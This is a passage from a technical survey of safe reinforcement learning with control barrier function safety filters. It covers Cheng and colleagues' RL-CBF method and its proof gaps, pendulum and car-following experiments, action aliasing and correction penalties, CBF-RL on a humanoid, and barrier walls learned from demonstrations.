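where c_k is the new correction and the sum in brackets holds those from earlier rounds. If the policy coasted in the first round and the filter added −2.5 m/s², the second round starts from a proposal of −2.5 m/s² even if the policy has learned nothing. The filter then has nothing to correct. Exploration now spreads around 2.5 m/s² of braking, and about half of it falls on the side of harder braking, where the filter does not interfere and different inputs earn different rewards. The learner can improve from there.

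However, the filter never corrects excessive caution. If the policy later learns to brake at 1 m/s² by itself, the stored correction raises the total to 3.5 m/s², and the filter leaves it unchanged. Only the reward can train the policy to brake less. Later training schemes combine the policy and filter differently. For example, *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) enforces the barrier during training to avoid the conservative behaviour of policies trained without it.

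Computing the sum exactly would mean storing every earlier policy and solving one quadratic program after another for each of them. Cheng and colleagues train a neural network, u_bar, to predict the sum from the state. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. In the first round, the policy proposes an input at each step, the filter corrects it and the machine carries out the result. The algorithm stores the state, the input, the next state, the reward and the correction.
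2. After the round, it fits the Gaussian process to the observed errors of the model.
3. The learning algorithm updates the policy.
4. The network u_bar learns to reproduce the stored corrections.
5. In the next round, the proposal is u_RL + u_bar. The filter corrects it, and the algorithm stores u_bar plus the new correction as the target for the next version of the network.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until training ends.

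The filter acts at every step, while the policy, the network and the Gaussian process change only between rounds.

### The two halves of the theorem

The paper's Theorem 2 has a part about safety and a part about reward. If the filter can always satisfy the tightened condition without slack, the original set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ. If it needs slack but the slack stays within its bound throughout the widened set, the widened set is. (The probability covers one state at a time, so k = 2 does not give 95% for a whole run.)

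This half still holds when a network approximates the sum of the past corrections, because the last quadratic program corrects the proposed action however badly u_bar predicts that sum. A poor network lowers the reward and may require larger corrections from the filter, but the proof does not rely on the network's accuracy.

The other half applies to TRPO. Let J be the expected total reward with discount factor ρ. Then

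J(proposed controller, round k) ≥ J(deployed controller, round k − 1) − 2AρΔ/(1 − ρ)².

Δ limits how far TRPO may change the policy in one update. A is the largest average gain or loss, over all states, from using the new proposal instead of the old controller for one step. The proposed controller is u_k − c_k, the input before its final correction, so the bound applies to a controller that the machine never runs. Cheng and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because the final correction shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to stay inside the set. They acknowledge that the bound is not guaranteed to hold once the network replaces the exact sum, as it does in the algorithm they test.

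The bound is loose even where it applies. With ρ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, it allows the total reward to fall by 198 times A, while a permanent loss of one unit of reward per step lowers the total by only 100.

The proof also has a gap. It treats the correction as a fixed shift in each state, so that two similar policies remain equally similar after correction, but the correction also depends on the proposal. Suppose the policy chooses randomly among weak braking commands, and the filter changes them all to exactly −2.5 m/s². The deployed controller then always brakes at 2.5 m/s². The next proposal adds a correction from the previous round to a fresh random choice, and it almost never equals −2.5 m/s² exactly. By the distance the proof uses, the deployed controller and the next proposal are as different as possible, although the policy has not changed.

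### A pendulum and a line of cars

The first experiment uses a simulated pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems. A motor at the pivot can apply up to 15 N·m of torque in either direction. The learner has to balance the pendulum while keeping its angle θ within 1 rad of upright. The penalty at each step is θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u², where ω is the rotation speed and u is the torque. The true mass and length are both 1, but the nominal model assumes 1.4 for both.

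With the filter, TRPO and DDPG came close to the best possible performance very quickly, and the pendulum never left the permitted range during training. Without it, both algorithms violated the limit severely. They sometimes found an equally good controller eventually, but more slowly and less reliably. In the first round of the filtered runs, the pendulum went to the edge of the range and stayed there, with the filter applying only the smallest correction needed to keep it inside. By the last round, the filter made no correction, and the pendulum moved quickly to upright.

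In the second experiment, five simulated cars follow one another along a straight road, and the learner controls the fourth. It has to save fuel and is penalized for gaps of 3 m or less, while the filter enforces a minimum gap of 2 m. The car's nominal model leaves out drag, and its models of the other drivers are slightly wrong. No run with the filter had any violations, while almost every trial without it had collisions, even late in training.

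DDPG failed to learn this task, with or without the filter. With the filter, it earned its highest rewards early on from a bad strategy of cruising, which used almost no fuel if the car behind happened to slow down. In most trials that car did not slow down, and the learner had to accelerate hard at the last moment. DDPG abandoned this strategy and never found a good one, but the filter kept the car at a safe distance throughout, which is good evidence for the separation between safety and learning.

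The test's actuator limits are loose, though. The appendix allows accelerations between −100 and 100, which is about ten times gravity if the unit is m/s². A car that can brake this hard and is closing in at 10 m/s can match the speed of the car ahead within half a metre. With the 5 m/s² of the earlier examples, it needs 10 m, and a filter based only on the gap would react far too late.

The simulated drivers also have random noise in their accelerations, while the theorem assumes that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The noise is Gaussian, which suits a Gaussian model. For a thesis, Cheng later examined recordings of real highway traffic and found that common models of uncertainty, including Gaussian ones, can be highly inaccurate about rare events.

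### The pendulum's limit cannot be held

The safety half of the theorem requires an admissible torque that satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the set. The pendulum is simple enough to check. Its true equations are

ω(next) = ω + (15 sin θ + 3u)Δt,
θ(next) = θ + ω(next)Δt,

with a time step Δt of 0.05 s in the standard version of the task. At θ = 1 rad, gravity accelerates the pendulum outwards at 15 sin 1 = 12.6 rad/s². Full inward torque contributes 45 rad/s² the other way, which leaves 32.4. In one step, this removes 32.4 · 0.05 = 1.6 rad/s of speed. A pendulum at the limit that is moving outwards at more than 1.6 rad/s will therefore be outside at the next step, whatever the motor does.

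The constraint set, which is the range from −1 to 1 rad, includes states from which no controller can keep the pendulum within that range, just as the car can be too close to the wall to stop. For example, a pendulum that passes upright at more than about 9.9 rad/s leaves the range even under full opposing torque.

The second part of the safety result, which allows a bounded slack ε, never applies to this limit either, because whatever bound one chooses, the widened set contains states that need more slack. Gym's standard pendulum has a maximum speed of 8 rad/s. With η = 0.5, a pendulum moving outwards at that speed needs a slack of 0.32 at 1 rad and 0.37 at 1.1 rad, and the slack it needs keeps growing as it moves farther outside the set.

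A barrier function that includes the speed could repair this. The paper does not state which p and q it uses for the pendulum, or which η. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, published its own version of the method in 2024. It uses four straight boundaries, which together require

|θ| + 0.01|ω| ≤ 1,

with η = 0.5 and k = 1.5. The speed term has the right form, but it is too small. At 0.97 rad and 3 rad/s outwards, the pendulum is exactly on the boundary of this set, and full inward torque still lets it reach 1.04 rad one step later.

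Such states are not hard to reach. Let the pendulum start at rest half a radian to the left of upright, with a learner that always pushes to the right at full torque. Give the filter an exact model and no margin. The equations then produce this run:

| Time (s) | Angle (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Torque after the filter (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.05 | −0.41 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 0.10 | −0.21 | 3.8 | 15 |
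| 0.15 | 0.08 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 8.1 | −15 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 6.2 | −15 |
| 0.30 | 1.03 | 4.5 | −15 |
| 0.35 | 1.17 | 2.9 | −15 |
| 0.40 | 1.24 | 1.4 | −15 |

At 0.15 s the filter reduces the torque by less than 1 N·m, because the next state will still satisfy the barrier condition. One step later, no torque satisfies it. The filter then applies full reverse torque and uses slack to relax the condition, but the pendulum swings out to 1.24 rad. Full reverse torque at 0.15 s would have stopped it before 0.4 rad.

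Raising the speed coefficient from 0.01 to 0.13 solves the problem for an exact model, and the same learner then approaches 1 rad without crossing it. The hardest state in the new set is upright at the highest permitted speed, 7.7 rad/s, where full torque is just enough. Halving η to 0.25 with the coefficient still at 0.01 also keeps this particular run inside, because a smaller η limits how fast the pendulum may approach the edge. A well-chosen η and a slow start may therefore explain how the filter in the 2019 experiments held a limit that it could not have held from every state.

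Cheng and colleagues assume they are given a valid safe set. They call this a "significant assumption" and note that finding such a set is difficult and computationally intensive. Without a valid set, the system may reach states from which it cannot remain safe. They leave learning the set to future work.

### A torque error in a model without torque

The wrong mass and length break another premise. The paper writes the residual as d(x), a function of the state alone. But the torque acts on the pendulum through the factor 3/(mass · length²), which is 3 for the true pendulum and 3/1.4³ = 1.09 for the nominal model. In terms of acceleration, the residual is

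4.3 sin θ + 1.91u.

At full torque the second term reaches 28.6 rad/s², while the first never exceeds 4.3 rad/s². So most of the error depends on the torque, which the Gaussian process does not take as an input.

Before any data are collected, the filter's model predicts that an outward torque of 15 N·m will accelerate the pendulum at 16 rad/s², but the true figure is 45 rad/s². The model underestimates the motor's braking power by the same factor. Underestimating the braking makes the filter conservative, but underestimating the outward acceleration lets the learner build up more speed than the model predicts.

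Data improve a Gaussian process's predictions only for torques similar to those already tried. In the first round, the filter held the pendulum near the edge, which takes 4.2 N·m of inward torque at 1 rad. A Gaussian process trained on these data correctly predicts that 4.2 N·m will hold the pendulum there.

Suppose instead that the data at 1 rad come from hard stops at the full 15 N·m. The true acceleration was −32.4 rad/s², and the nominal model predicted −7.4. The Gaussian process attributes the difference of −25 to the state. With the motor off, the corrected model therefore predicts an acceleration of −16 rad/s², towards upright, although the real pendulum accelerates outwards at 12.6. If the pendulum is at rest at the limit, a filter that relies on this mean would accept an outward torque of 14 N·m. As with the heavy quadrotor, the standard deviation does not reveal the error.

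The control-affine kernel described earlier can represent this error, but only if the data include different torques. Castañeda and colleagues observe that collecting data that fully describe the uncertainty would require exciting the system in every control direction, which might itself be unsafe.

### What happened in later reruns

Other researchers have not always reproduced the violation-free results. Huang, Li and Han (2022), in *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control*, trained DDPG on the pendulum for 150 episodes of 200 steps, with the same limits on angle and torque and the same errors in the model. With a quadratic-program filter of the 2019 type, the pendulum sometimes left the permitted range. Their own filter, which uses polynomial barrier functions instead of straight boundaries, kept it inside throughout. The pendulum's speed could reach 60 rad/s here, far too fast for the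 motor to stop it within the range. Huang, Li and Han do not explain the violations, but the invalid set and the missing torque term are both plausible causes.

A student project by Hamilton (2020), *A Brief Look into How Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Compare*, reran the authors' DDPG code with three random seeds. It narrowed the permitted range to 15° and limited the torque to 2 N·m. After training, Hamilton tested each controller 100 times from starts close to rest within that range:

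| Controller | Seeds safe in all 100 tests | Seeds unsafe in all 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 3 | 0 |
| Plain DDPG, trained only from starts inside the range | 3 | 0 |
| RL-CBF with DDPG | 2 | 1 |
| The same policy without the filter and the correction network | 1 | 2 |

The limits make this a much harder test of the filter than the original. At 15°, full torque exceeds gravity by only 2.1 rad/s², compared with 32.4 at the edge of the original range. Beyond about 24°, the motor cannot hold the pendulum still. A small mistake is enough to make the pendulum unrecoverable, and the failed seed may reflect the weak motor more than the algorithm. The table describes finished controllers, so it does not show that plain DDPG was safe while learning. The last row is a doubtful comparison because the correction network is part of what RL-CBF has learned, and removing it leaves an incomplete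 controller.

Hamilton's finding about learning speed casts more doubt on the original comparison. The RL-CBF code redraws the starting state until it falls inside the permitted range, whereas plain DDPG starts at any angle, including hanging straight down. When Hamilton trained plain DDPG only from starts inside the range, it learned about as quickly as RL-CBF. If the 2019 baselines also started at any angle, some of their violations occurred before they took any action, and some of the filter's apparent advantage in learning speed came from easier starts. Three seeds on one altered task are too little evidence to determine how much, but a fair comparison would give both learners the same starting states.

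## How a learner should treat the filter

When a filter changes an action, the reward comes from the action executed, which is not the one the policy proposed. For example, when the policy proposed coasting and the filter made the car brake at 2.5 m/s², the reward came from the braking. Cheng and colleagues handled this by adding the filter's past corrections to the policy's later proposals. Most later designs do not add these corrections, and they differ in which of the two actions they credit with the reward.

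### One braking decision

The car is again 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s. The filter allows only accelerations of −2.5 m/s² or below, so a proposal p becomes the executed acceleration e = min(p, −2.5). Suppose the reward is −(e + 3)² and only this one decision counts. The best action is to brake at 3 m/s², which the filter permits. The policy currently proposes coasting (p = 0), so the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² and the reward is −0.25.

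Algorithms such as DDPG use a policy, called the actor, and a second network, called the critic, that predicts the total reward. Training shifts the actor's proposal in the direction that raises the critic's prediction. In which direction does this shift the coasting policy's proposal?

The simplest design credits the proposed action and treats the filter as part of the environment, like the road or the brakes. The critic learns that every proposal above −2.5 m/s² earns a reward of −0.25. Its slope at p = 0 is therefore zero, and the actor receives no gradient. Random exploration can solve this, but only if the noise is large. With a standard deviation of 1 m/s², about one proposal in 160 falls below −2.5 m/s², where rewards differ, compared with one in 3.5 million at 0.5 m/s².

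A learner can instead credit the executed action. If every proposal was close to zero, every stored action is exactly −2.5, so the critic has been trained at only one point. The actor's update still uses the critic's slope at p = 0, where there are no data. That slope depends on how the network extrapolates and may have the right sign by luck.

In the third design, the filter becomes the last layer of the policy. The critic judges the executed action, and the learner uses the chain rule to work out how the proposal affects it:

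slope for the proposal = (slope of the critic at e) × (de/dp).

The critic's slope at −2.5 is −1, which correctly points towards harder braking. But for every proposal above −2.5, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action, so de/dp is zero and the product of the two is again zero.

Penalising the filter's correction gives the policy a direction in which to improve. The designer subtracts w(p − e)² from the reward, choosing the weight w. With w = 1, the slope at p = 0 is −2 · 2.5 = −5, so the proposal moves towards −2.5. The penalty is zero there, but ordinary exploration now tries slightly harder braking about half the time. The harder braking earns more reward, so the learner continues to −3. A penalty can be added to any of the other three designs, although it helps some more than others.

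### Action aliasing

A filter can map many unsafe proposals to the same executed action, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the filter picks the closest safe action, the aliased proposals are those that lie straight out from the same point on the boundary of the safe actions.

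With several inputs, only part of the information disappears. If the car also steers and the barrier condition limits only its acceleration, the policy can still learn to steer while the filter corrects its braking. In general, if n is the unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary, differentiating through the filter multiplies the critic's slope by I − nnᵀ, which removes the component along n and keeps the rest. At a corner, where two constraints bind at once, differentiating through the filter removes two components.

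Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is placed in the environment or in the policy. For some algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), training is also identical. A2C samples proposed actions at random and makes those that did better than expected more likely. Its critic estimates the value of states instead of actions, so the filter's placement doesn't affect training.

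The choice does matter for algorithms with a deterministic policy. Differentiating through the filter always removes the slope, whereas a critic trained on proposals becomes flat only if it learns the true values. An imperfect critic smooths over the flat region and may leave a usable slope. Markgraf and colleagues got results consistent with this when they trained TD3, a refinement of DDPG, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs each. Without penalties, the differentiable filter was slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several runs failed to converge.

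Adding a penalty reversed the ranking, with the differentiable version matching or beating the penalised environment version on every task, at 3 to 12 times the computing time. Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of adding the penalty. One penalises the distance between each proposal and its correction directly in the actor's update, which can move a proposal to the boundary of the safe set but no further. The other trains a second critic to predict all future corrections, so the policy also learns to avoid states in which the filter will have to act. The second critic worked better where the best actions were well inside the safe set, and the direct penalty worked better in navigation, where the shortest path runs along the obstacles. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so all the results are optimistic. The filter in these experiments enforces precomputed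 invariant sets rather than a barrier condition, but the geometry of the correction is the same.

Aliasing can stall learning when the filter is part of the environment. Kushwaha and Biron trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random, behind a barrier filter on two cart-and-pole tasks. Four of the ten runs never learned, with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's prediction varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned.

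A penalty on corrections, with a weight of 0.3 after scaling by half the action range, brought all four runs back to returns of 134 to 137 without violations and did not affect the healthy runs. Crediting the executed action was less reliable. Even with the penalty, one run in ten stalled at a return of 31 and violated a protected constraint in 92% of its test episodes. That version also trained about six times more slowly, because it had to solve the filter for every action in the critic's training targets. Both critics gave the same results on the other seven tasks, so a study of only one or two tasks could easily miss the problem.

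### How large the penalty should be

A penalty that restarts learning does not necessarily produce a policy that is safe without the filter. Suppose the car's reward is changed to −e², so that coasting would earn the most reward and the best permitted action is to brake at exactly 2.5 m/s². Suppose also that the policy explores by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The average proposal that maximises the expected reward is then −2.05 m/s² with a penalty weight of w = 1 and −2.58 m/s² with w = 10. Below a weight of about 7, the policy settles on the unsafe side of the boundary, because occasional overbraking lowers its expected reward more than the corrections do. A policy trained with w = 1 therefore still needs the filter after training ends and the noise is switched off.

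Raising the weight has its own drawbacks. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a weight of 1 only partly recovered one of the stalled runs. Markgraf and colleagues found that large weights could badly reduce the return on the pendulum when the filter was part of the environment.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied the penalty together with two other changes to training: filtering the actions, and starting each episode only from states where the filter has a solution. Of the penalties they compared, the squared size of the correction gave the best results. A constant penalty each time the filter acts does not depend on how unsafe the proposed action was. They write that on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's actions, must store the proposed action, since the policy did not choose the corrected one. Off-policy methods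 can store either, and storing the corrected action treats the filter as an expert to imitate.

The predictive filter searches at every step for a sequence of inputs that ends in a known safe set, then applies the first input. It was tested with a simulated quadrotor and a real Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone. With the filter on, training had no constraint violations, needed less experience and gave better final performance. The difference was most visible in flight. A policy trained without the filter tracked its path poorly once the filter was switched on, because it kept heading for the constraint and the filter kept stopping it, a pattern called chattering. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 flew more smoothly and followed the path better.

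Hamilton reran the code of Cheng and colleagues and found that safe starting states alone can make learning look faster. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their three changes both separately and together, so their comparison is more informative than the 2019 one.

### Differentiating through a robust filter

Emam, Notomista and colleagues built the differentiable design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), before the analysis of aliasing existed. They objected that the method of Cheng and colleagues needs barrier functions with flat boundaries, that its network only approximates the past corrections, and that the learning algorithm's update does not account for what the filter does.

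Their filter works in continuous time, so a curved barrier function still gives a quadratic program. It uses a Gaussian process to allow for the worst likely residual. This amounts to the tightened condition described earlier and has the same limits, since the bound with k = 2 holds for only one state at a time and the residual must depend only on the state.

The learning algorithm is SAC. Its critic trains on the executed action, and the policy's update passes through the quadratic program. The Gaussian process also lets the algorithm simulate a few steps with the learned model from states the system has visited. Training on these simulated steps reduces the real experience needed when the reward function is known. Emam and colleagues keep the simulations short because model errors grow with every step. They also propose learning the task separately from the safety constraints, so that a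 policy can move to a place with different obstacles without retraining. In their experiments, the method kept the system safe during training, guided exploration well and transferred better to new constraints than the alternatives.

They argue that a learner that treats the filter as part of the environment struggles near unsafe states, where the corrections change abruptly. Markgraf and colleagues found the opposite for TD3 without penalties. The two results do not strictly conflict, since Markgraf and colleagues left SAC out of their analysis, and SAC's reward for randomness pushes some proposals into the region where the slope is not zero. By the calculation in the braking example, though, each corrected proposal still adds nothing to the critic's part of the update in the corrected direction. Differentiating through the filter therefore seems worthwhile only when combined with a penalty.

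### Can the filter come off after training?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that the filter stays on, so their policy can depend on it. Yang and colleagues want to remove it. Their CBF-RL method filters every action during training and adds two barrier terms to the reward. The first, min(dh/dt + γh, 0), is evaluated for the proposed action and gives a penalty proportional to the violation. The second compares the proposed action with the corrected one, and its penalty never exceeds 1. The first term matters when corrections are large, because the second then barely changes. For the coasting car, the first term equals −5, and each extra 1 m/s² of braking raises it by 2.

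The main test is a point robot that chooses its own velocity and must reach a goal among obstacles. Four versions were trained in 4,096 parallel simulations, and each was tested on 1,000 random layouts. Success means reaching the goal.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
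| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The second row is the clearest evidence in this literature that a policy can become dependent on the filter. A policy trained with a filter and no penalty did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one, because it had learned that steering into obstacles did not reduce its reward.

With the barrier reward, the policy keeps most of its ability when the filter is removed, but its failure rate still rose from 1.0% to 7.3%. Training with the filter also added little to what the reward alone had taught. Policies trained with and without it succeeded on 92.7% and 91.9% of layouts, a difference within chance for 1,000 layouts. The gap widened to about four points, 91.7% against 87.6%, when the policies were trained with random disturbances. A stronger reason to filter during training is that it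 prevented collisions while the policy was learning and made learning faster. The barrier terms carry a weight of 100 in this task, while reaching the goal earns 1 and full-speed progress earns 20 per step, so the policy had a strong incentive to avoid triggering the filter.

Kushwaha and Biron's policies, trained with the filter and the penalty, learned to be nearly safe without the filter on some tasks but not on others. On the quadrotor tasks, an average of at most 2.1% of episodes were unsafe on any task with the filter off, while plain SAC was unsafe in 39% of episodes on the hardest one. On one cart-and-pole task, however, the filter-trained policies were unsafe in 29.5% of episodes with the filter off, hardly better than the 32.4% for plain SAC. A penalty weight of 0.3 had been enough to restart learning on that task, but not to make the policy safe without the filter.

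### A humanoid without a runtime filter

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The policy sets the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For obstacles, the barrier function is the distance between the robot and a cylinder around the obstacle. For stairs, it is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the face of the next step, to keep the toe from catching.

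The robot changed its walking velocity to avoid obstacles even when its commands pointed straight at them. It located the obstacles with a camera but climbed stairs using only measurements from its own joints. It climbed wooden steps 14 cm high, concrete steps outdoors and steps 30 cm high, on which a policy trained without the barrier changes stumbled. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on foot impact, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the barrier function. The paper does not report the number of trials or falls on the hardware.

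What does theory say about this robot? The filter works in continuous time and the simulation in steps of length Δt. For a point that sets its own velocity, Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

h ≥ (1 − γΔt)^k h(0) − μ/(γΔt),

where μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. This is the widened set of the previous section, with γΔt in place of η and μ in place of the slack. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. But a walking humanoid cannot change its velocity at once, any more than the car can, and a barrier function that measures only distance ignores the time it needs to stop. The theorem also assumes that the filter is running. For the robot on the stairs, safety is an experimental finding.

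Yang and colleagues have a practical reason to accept this. Noisy position estimates make a runtime filter hard to use on a humanoid, and they argue that a policy trained on noisy observations can learn to allow for the noise. A designer can still use both the trained policy and the runtime filter. In their navigation test, the version with the filter on did best in every comparison.

### Adding the filter after training

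The opposite order is to train without the filter and add it at the end. The filter then makes corrections that were absent from the policy's training, as the quadrotor's chattering showed. How serious this problem is depends on how often the filter has to act.

Kushwaha and Biron added their filter to 120 policies trained without one and tested each for certification on fresh episodes. The filter raised the number that passed from 78 to 114. On the cart-and-pole tasks, it raised the number of plain SAC policies that passed from none to all ten, while their average return fell only from 138 to 133. On the walking and running robots, all ten passed with the filter too, but their average return fell from 7,267 to 543. These policies had learned to run far above the speed limit, and the filter held them back at almost every step.

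Training with the filter doubled the certified policies' average return on the same two robots, to about 1,100. But policies trained with an ordinary penalty on violations, and filtered only afterwards, averaged 2,337. They already kept to the speed limit, so the filter had little to correct. Over-correction therefore seems to come from training that ignores the constraint. A designer can teach the constraint without a filter if violations during training are harmless, but on a physical machine they are not. In simulation, the filter reduced violations during training, for example to 5.7 per 1,000 steps on one quadrotor task, compared with 13.8 with the penalty.

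*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter does not limit how good the final policy can be, provided the filter is permissive enough. In simulation, it finds that filtered SAC eventually performs as well as unfiltered SAC. Many barrier filters are not permissive enough. With γ = 0.5, a car moving at 10 m/s must start braking 30 m from the wall, although it could keep that speed for another 20 m and still stop in time. If the fastest safe approach is to brake late, training behind this filter will not find it.

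### The cost of solving the filter

A robot can quickly solve the one quadratic program it needs per step, but training on one second of walking in each of 4,096 simulations, at 50 actions per second, requires solving 204,800. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.4 milliseconds per solve for their filter. At that speed, solving them one after another would take 82 seconds.

With a single barrier condition and no input limits, there is no need for a solver. Write the condition as aᵀu ≥ b. If the proposal p fails it, the closest input that passes is

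u = p + a(b − aᵀp)/|a|².

For the coasting car, a = −2 and b = 5, so u = 0 + (−2)(5)/4 = −2.5. Yang and colleagues use this formula, which graphics processors can evaluate for thousands of simulations at once. However, it can return a braking command stronger than the car can produce.

*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, December 2025) extended the explicit solution to any number of constraints, including limits on the inputs. The idea is to guess which constraints are binding, treat those as equations and solve them directly. The guess is correct if it passes two checks, both simple arithmetic: each constraint guessed to be binding pushes the input away from the proposal, and all the others hold with room to spare.

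With p constraints there are up to 2^p guesses, so ten constraints give up to 1,024. Mestres and colleagues avoid searching through them. The binding constraints usually stay the same from one step to the next, so their method reuses the last formula while it passes the checks and calls a solver only when the formula fails. The method also appeals to aircraft engineers, who would otherwise have to certify a solver for every flight condition.

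The proof assumes that the filter has a solution and that the binding constraints are linearly independent. The second assumption fails for the car on the edge of its largest safe set, where the barrier condition requires at least 5 m/s² of braking and the brakes allow at most 5. Two constraints then bind a single input, so they cannot be linearly independent.

*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) drops the filter even from training. It considers vehicles crossing an intersection together, where every pair adds a constraint that involves both vehicles' actions. The method inserts the proposed actions into the barrier conditions and penalises any shortfall. The resulting policies earned more reward than those trained with penalties based on distance or time to collision, and the result depended less on how the penalty was tuned. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) uses an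 optimiser only as a teacher. During training, the optimiser finds corrections that satisfy a learned barrier condition over several future steps, and a transformer network learns to reproduce them from past observations. In simulated navigation, the network was safer and faster than the methods it was compared with. Neither approach checks the action that the machine finally carries out, so the invariance proof does not apply to either.

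## Learning the boundary from demonstrations and keeping learned motions inside it

In the previous sections, the designer knew where the machine was allowed to go but not exactly how it would respond to commands. A robot arm that repeats a taught movement poses the opposite problem. A computer plans the path of the hand using exactly known equations, and a separate motor controller makes the arm follow that path. The computer has no information about where the table ends or which part of the workbench is off limits, but a person beside the arm knows these limits and can demonstrate them.

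### Motions stored as velocity fields

The simplest way to teach a robot a movement is to record its hand's positions and play them back, but the recording is of little use if the hand starts somewhere else or someone delays it on the way. A dynamical-system motion primitive instead stores a rule, dx/dt = f(x), that gives the hand a velocity at every position x and leads it to the goal x* from wherever it is.

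One well-known method is the stable estimator of dynamical systems (SEDS), which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard published in 2011. It blends several linear rules,

f(x) = w₁(x)A₁(x − x*) + w₂(x)A₂(x − x*) + …,

where the weights are positive, add up to one and depend on the position. Training fits the matrices to the demonstrated velocities, but admits only matrices for which A + Aᵀ is negative definite. This ensures that (x − x*)ᵀf(x) < 0 everywhere except at the goal, so the hand always gets closer to the goal. SEDS therefore cannot accurately reproduce a movement that has to back away from the goal first.

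Dynamic movement primitives are older and can back away. A spring pulls the hand's position y towards the goal g, a damper slows it down and a learned push F shapes the path:

τ dz/dt = α(β(g − y) − z) + F(s),  τ dy/dt = z,  τ ds/dt = −α_s s.

Here z is the scaled velocity, τ sets the duration, and α, β and α_s are positive constants. s acts as a clock that runs down from 1 towards 0. F is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions of s, with weights fitted to the demonstration. In the usual form, F fades out as s approaches zero, so the spring can bring the hand to the goal. However, F depends on s and not on the hand's position, so if someone holds the arm, F keeps changing and no longer matches where the hand is.

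Neither method takes account of obstacles or the edges of the workspace.

### Showing the robot a wall

Saveriano and Lee (2019), in *Learning Barrier Functions for Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamical Systems*, let a person mark the boundary by guiding the arm along it. Their algorithm represents the boundary as a set of flat walls, each with its own barrier function

h(x) = nᵀx + a.

The unit vector n points from the wall into the permitted side, so h is the signed distance to the wall, negative beyond it.

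Principal component analysis finds n. It computes the direction in which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Points along a wall spread very little perpendicular to it, so the last direction is perpendicular to the wall. Suppose the hand moves in a plane, the goal is at (0, 0), and the first two stored points are (0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3). These points differ only in x₂, so n = (1, 0). The wall must pass through their average, (0.8, 0.2), which gives h = x₁ − 0.8. This is negative at the goal, so the algorithm reverses the signs and stores h = 0.8 − x₁.

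What happens to the next point depends on its distance from the wall and a threshold δ, which allows for noise. With δ = 0.02, for example:

- At (0.79, 0.5), h is 0.01. The point lies on the wall, and the algorithm can use it to refine n and a.
- At (0.6, 0.5), h is 0.2. The person seems to be showing a different wall, so the algorithm stores the point and fits a new wall once it has two such points.
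- At (0.85, 0.4), h is −0.05. The person has pushed the hand through the wall, and the algorithm deletes it.

The same rule applies with several walls. A point counts towards a new wall only if it is more than δ inside every existing wall, and a push through any wall deletes that wall.

Deletion lets a person correct a mistake without a keyboard. But the algorithm cannot distinguish corrections from accidents, so bumping the arm through a wall also deletes that wall.

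A wall fitted to so few points is also sensitive to noise. The robot in the paper stored ten positions a second, so a hand moving at 10 cm/s leaves points 1 cm apart. If one of two points is off by 1 mm, the wall tilts by about 6° and is 5 cm out of place half a metre away. Refining the wall with later points reduces this error. In three dimensions the algorithm needs three points, which do not determine a plane if they come from a straight stroke.

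The algorithm approximates a curved boundary with several walls. This works if the permitted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. Where the boundary bends inward, later points fall beyond an earlier wall, and the algorithm deletes that wall while the person is still tracing.

### Correcting the velocity

The planner adds a correction u to the velocity, dx/dt = f(x) + u, and chooses the smallest u for which every wall satisfies the barrier condition. For a single wall the solution is

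u = −n(nᵀf + γh) if nᵀf + γh is negative, and u = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the hand is at x₁ = 0.75, 0.05 from the wall at 0.8, with γ = 10. The barrier condition allows it to approach the wall at 10 · 0.05 = 0.5. If the motion primitive proposes the velocity (1, 0.4), the planner changes it to (0.5, 0.4). The hand slows down in the direction of the wall and keeps its speed along it. (The wall formulas printed in the paper cannot be the ones its simulations used, because three of the four exclude the goal.)

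The planner here can change the velocity instantly, so it needs no braking distance, and any flat wall gives a valid control barrier function. Saveriano and Lee extend this to every system in which the matrix G that multiplies the input has full column rank, but that condition is too weak. The car in the first section has G = (0, 1), which has full column rank, yet its acceleration does not appear in the first derivative of its distance to the wall.

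When several walls matter at once, the paper uses the formula

u = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b.

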